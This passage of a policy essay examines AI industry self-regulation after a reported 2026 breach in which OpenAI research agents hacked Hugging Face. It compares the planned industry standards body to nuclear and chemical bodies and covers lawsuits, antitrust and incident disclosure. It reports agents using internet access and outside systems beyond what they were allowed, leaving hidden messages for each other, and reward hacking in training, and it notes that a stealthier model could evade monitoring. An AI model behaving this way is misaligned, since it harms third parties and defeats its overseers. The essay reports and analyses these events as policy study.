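These valuations also strengthen the case for relying on owners' self-interest. If OpenAI is worth $1.4 trillion and a catastrophe would destroy it, a safeguard that cuts the yearly risk by 0.001 is worth $1.4 billion a year to its owners, more than society's total gain in the running example. But this argument depends on owners expecting a catastrophe to end the company. Events in the months after July gave them little reason to expect that, though a break-in with no reported deaths is weak evidence of what would follow a disaster.

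Hugging Face, the main victim, did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the complete record of what the agents had done. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) described the request as his alternative to a lawsuit. OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). The $100 million was less than 0.01% of the valuation OpenAI was seeking.

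Governments acted more slowly but posed a greater threat. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states told it to preserve documents. On 16 November California sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If California wins a large award, other developers will have much more reason to fear the next breach than their customers have given them.

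### A standards body without a regulator

The breach did affect how rivals behaved. In the weeks afterwards, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. By September the leading developers were talking publicly about checking one another. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted outside evaluators inside each company with employee-level access.

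Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went furthest by planning a shared standards body. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an American standards body in an essay in July, and private talks were already under way when Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the project three days later. The three companies hope to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It is expected to set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

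The authority is modeled on FINRA, the brokerage regulator that works under a federal agency. The developers wanted federal oversight too, but decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Nobody has yet set out what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

| | Who checks | What can happen to a company that falls behind | Record |
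|---|---|---|---|
| **INPO** | Visiting teams that include staff from other plants | Embarrassment before peers, dearer insurance, and a regulator that can close the plant | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, with help from regulation and the profit motive |
| **Responsible Care before certification** | Each company checked itself | No explicit penalty | More pollution than at comparable plants, but fewer accidents |
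| **Mining-dam standard** | Independent reviewers and auditors | Pressure from shareholders | Too early to tell |
| **Planned AI standards authority** | Outside auditors that it certifies | Undecided | None |

As planned, the authority would have better inspections than early Responsible Care but might have no stronger sanctions. It also can't make anyone join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta did sign the White House accord, which has no legal force. A company that stayed out would save the cost of the authority's tests and still benefit if the others' care kept the industry out of trouble. Nuclear operators avoided this problem by tying INPO membership to insurance that every plant needed. Dattani and his co-authors propose a mutual insurer that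 could do the same for AI.

Developers keep signing shared promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed ten principles for responsible development in early December. The principles were drafted after a meeting that King Charles III hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The chemical companies' experience suggests that such principles do little unless somebody can check whether signatories comply and penalise those that don't.

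Developers who cooperate on safety also risk breaking competition law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slower pace of development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

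The suit may well fail, since public statements are weak evidence of an agreement. But the plaintiffs are customers who object that the companies might slow down. If rivals police each other by delaying a dangerous model, customers have to wait for the product, while the benefit goes mostly to people who aren't customers. Nuclear operators never faced quite this problem, because inspections by other companies didn't change the electricity a utility's customers received.

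### Discipline after the accident

All three older industries organised themselves only after people had died or a reactor had melted. Nuclear operators took nine months, American chemical companies took four years, and mining companies acted only after a second disaster. They probably waited because a backlash seems remote until it happens, while companies must pay for inspections at once.

AI developers may be doing better. Their talks began before any AI disaster as bad as Bhopal, and OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot". But a company can easily miss smaller warnings, as OpenAI did in the months before the breach. A team there noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. The people who handled a related outage in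 early July didn't understand why the messages mattered. On 29 September the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

Rivals could hardly have pressured OpenAI over this, because they knew nothing about it. Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own model on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. If the victim had been a small firm without good security staff, the industry might have heard about it much later.

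### Reasons to keep quiet

A company that admits a near miss embarrasses its competitors too, so they may prefer that it say nothing. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal poor practices at both companies. Trout recounts that the companies abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear operators, who wanted to avoid further bad publicity. Concern for their shared reputation led the operators to keep information from the public, even while it led them to make their plants safer.

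A failure to share a warning had helped cause the Three Mile Island accident. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where workers later found the corroded lid, and the operators misread the situation. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants with the same design. The warning didn't reach Three Mile Island, where the same kind of valve stuck open eighteen months later and the operators made a similar mistake.

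INPO's solution was to share reports of such events among operators in confidence. Companies report more when a report won't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and the engineers who most need the information get it. But outsiders then have to trust the industry's judgment of itself. That trust is more reasonable in nuclear power because a regulator has access to the plants, whereas there is no such regulator alongside the planned AI authority.

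METR has documented dozens of incidents of AI agents misbehaving across the major companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. It is uncertain whether companies would do this willingly. There is some evidence that they would, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents, and OpenAI published a long technical report and let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. But these steps came after Hugging Face had made the subject impossible to avoid. The first company to reveal a new kind of failure would have much more to lose, because the likely response would be a lawsuit like California's.

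### An accident too large to learn from

The Three Mile Island accident wrecked a reactor and frightened the country, but outsiders' claims and related legal expenses came to only about $71 million, and the operators had decades of future business to protect. Bhopal was far worse, yet the chemical industry survived and reformed itself. Reputational pressure depends on the industry getting another chance after an accident. If the first AI catastrophe did as much damage as COVID-19, or more, the industry might well reform afterwards, but the reforms would not help the outsiders it had already harmed.

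Developers would then have to learn everything they need from smaller accidents, and they did learn something in July. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, which may have made the research model more likely to do the same to other people's systems. OpenAI has since isolated models more strictly during testing and put more computing power into monitoring their reasoning.

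Small accidents are a good guide to a large one only if the large one would start the same way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were easier to catch than the systems developers fear. They left messages where staff could find them, and in early July they overloaded one of OpenAI's servers until it failed. A model trying to avoid notice would do neither, so the industry might get no warning before a large accident.
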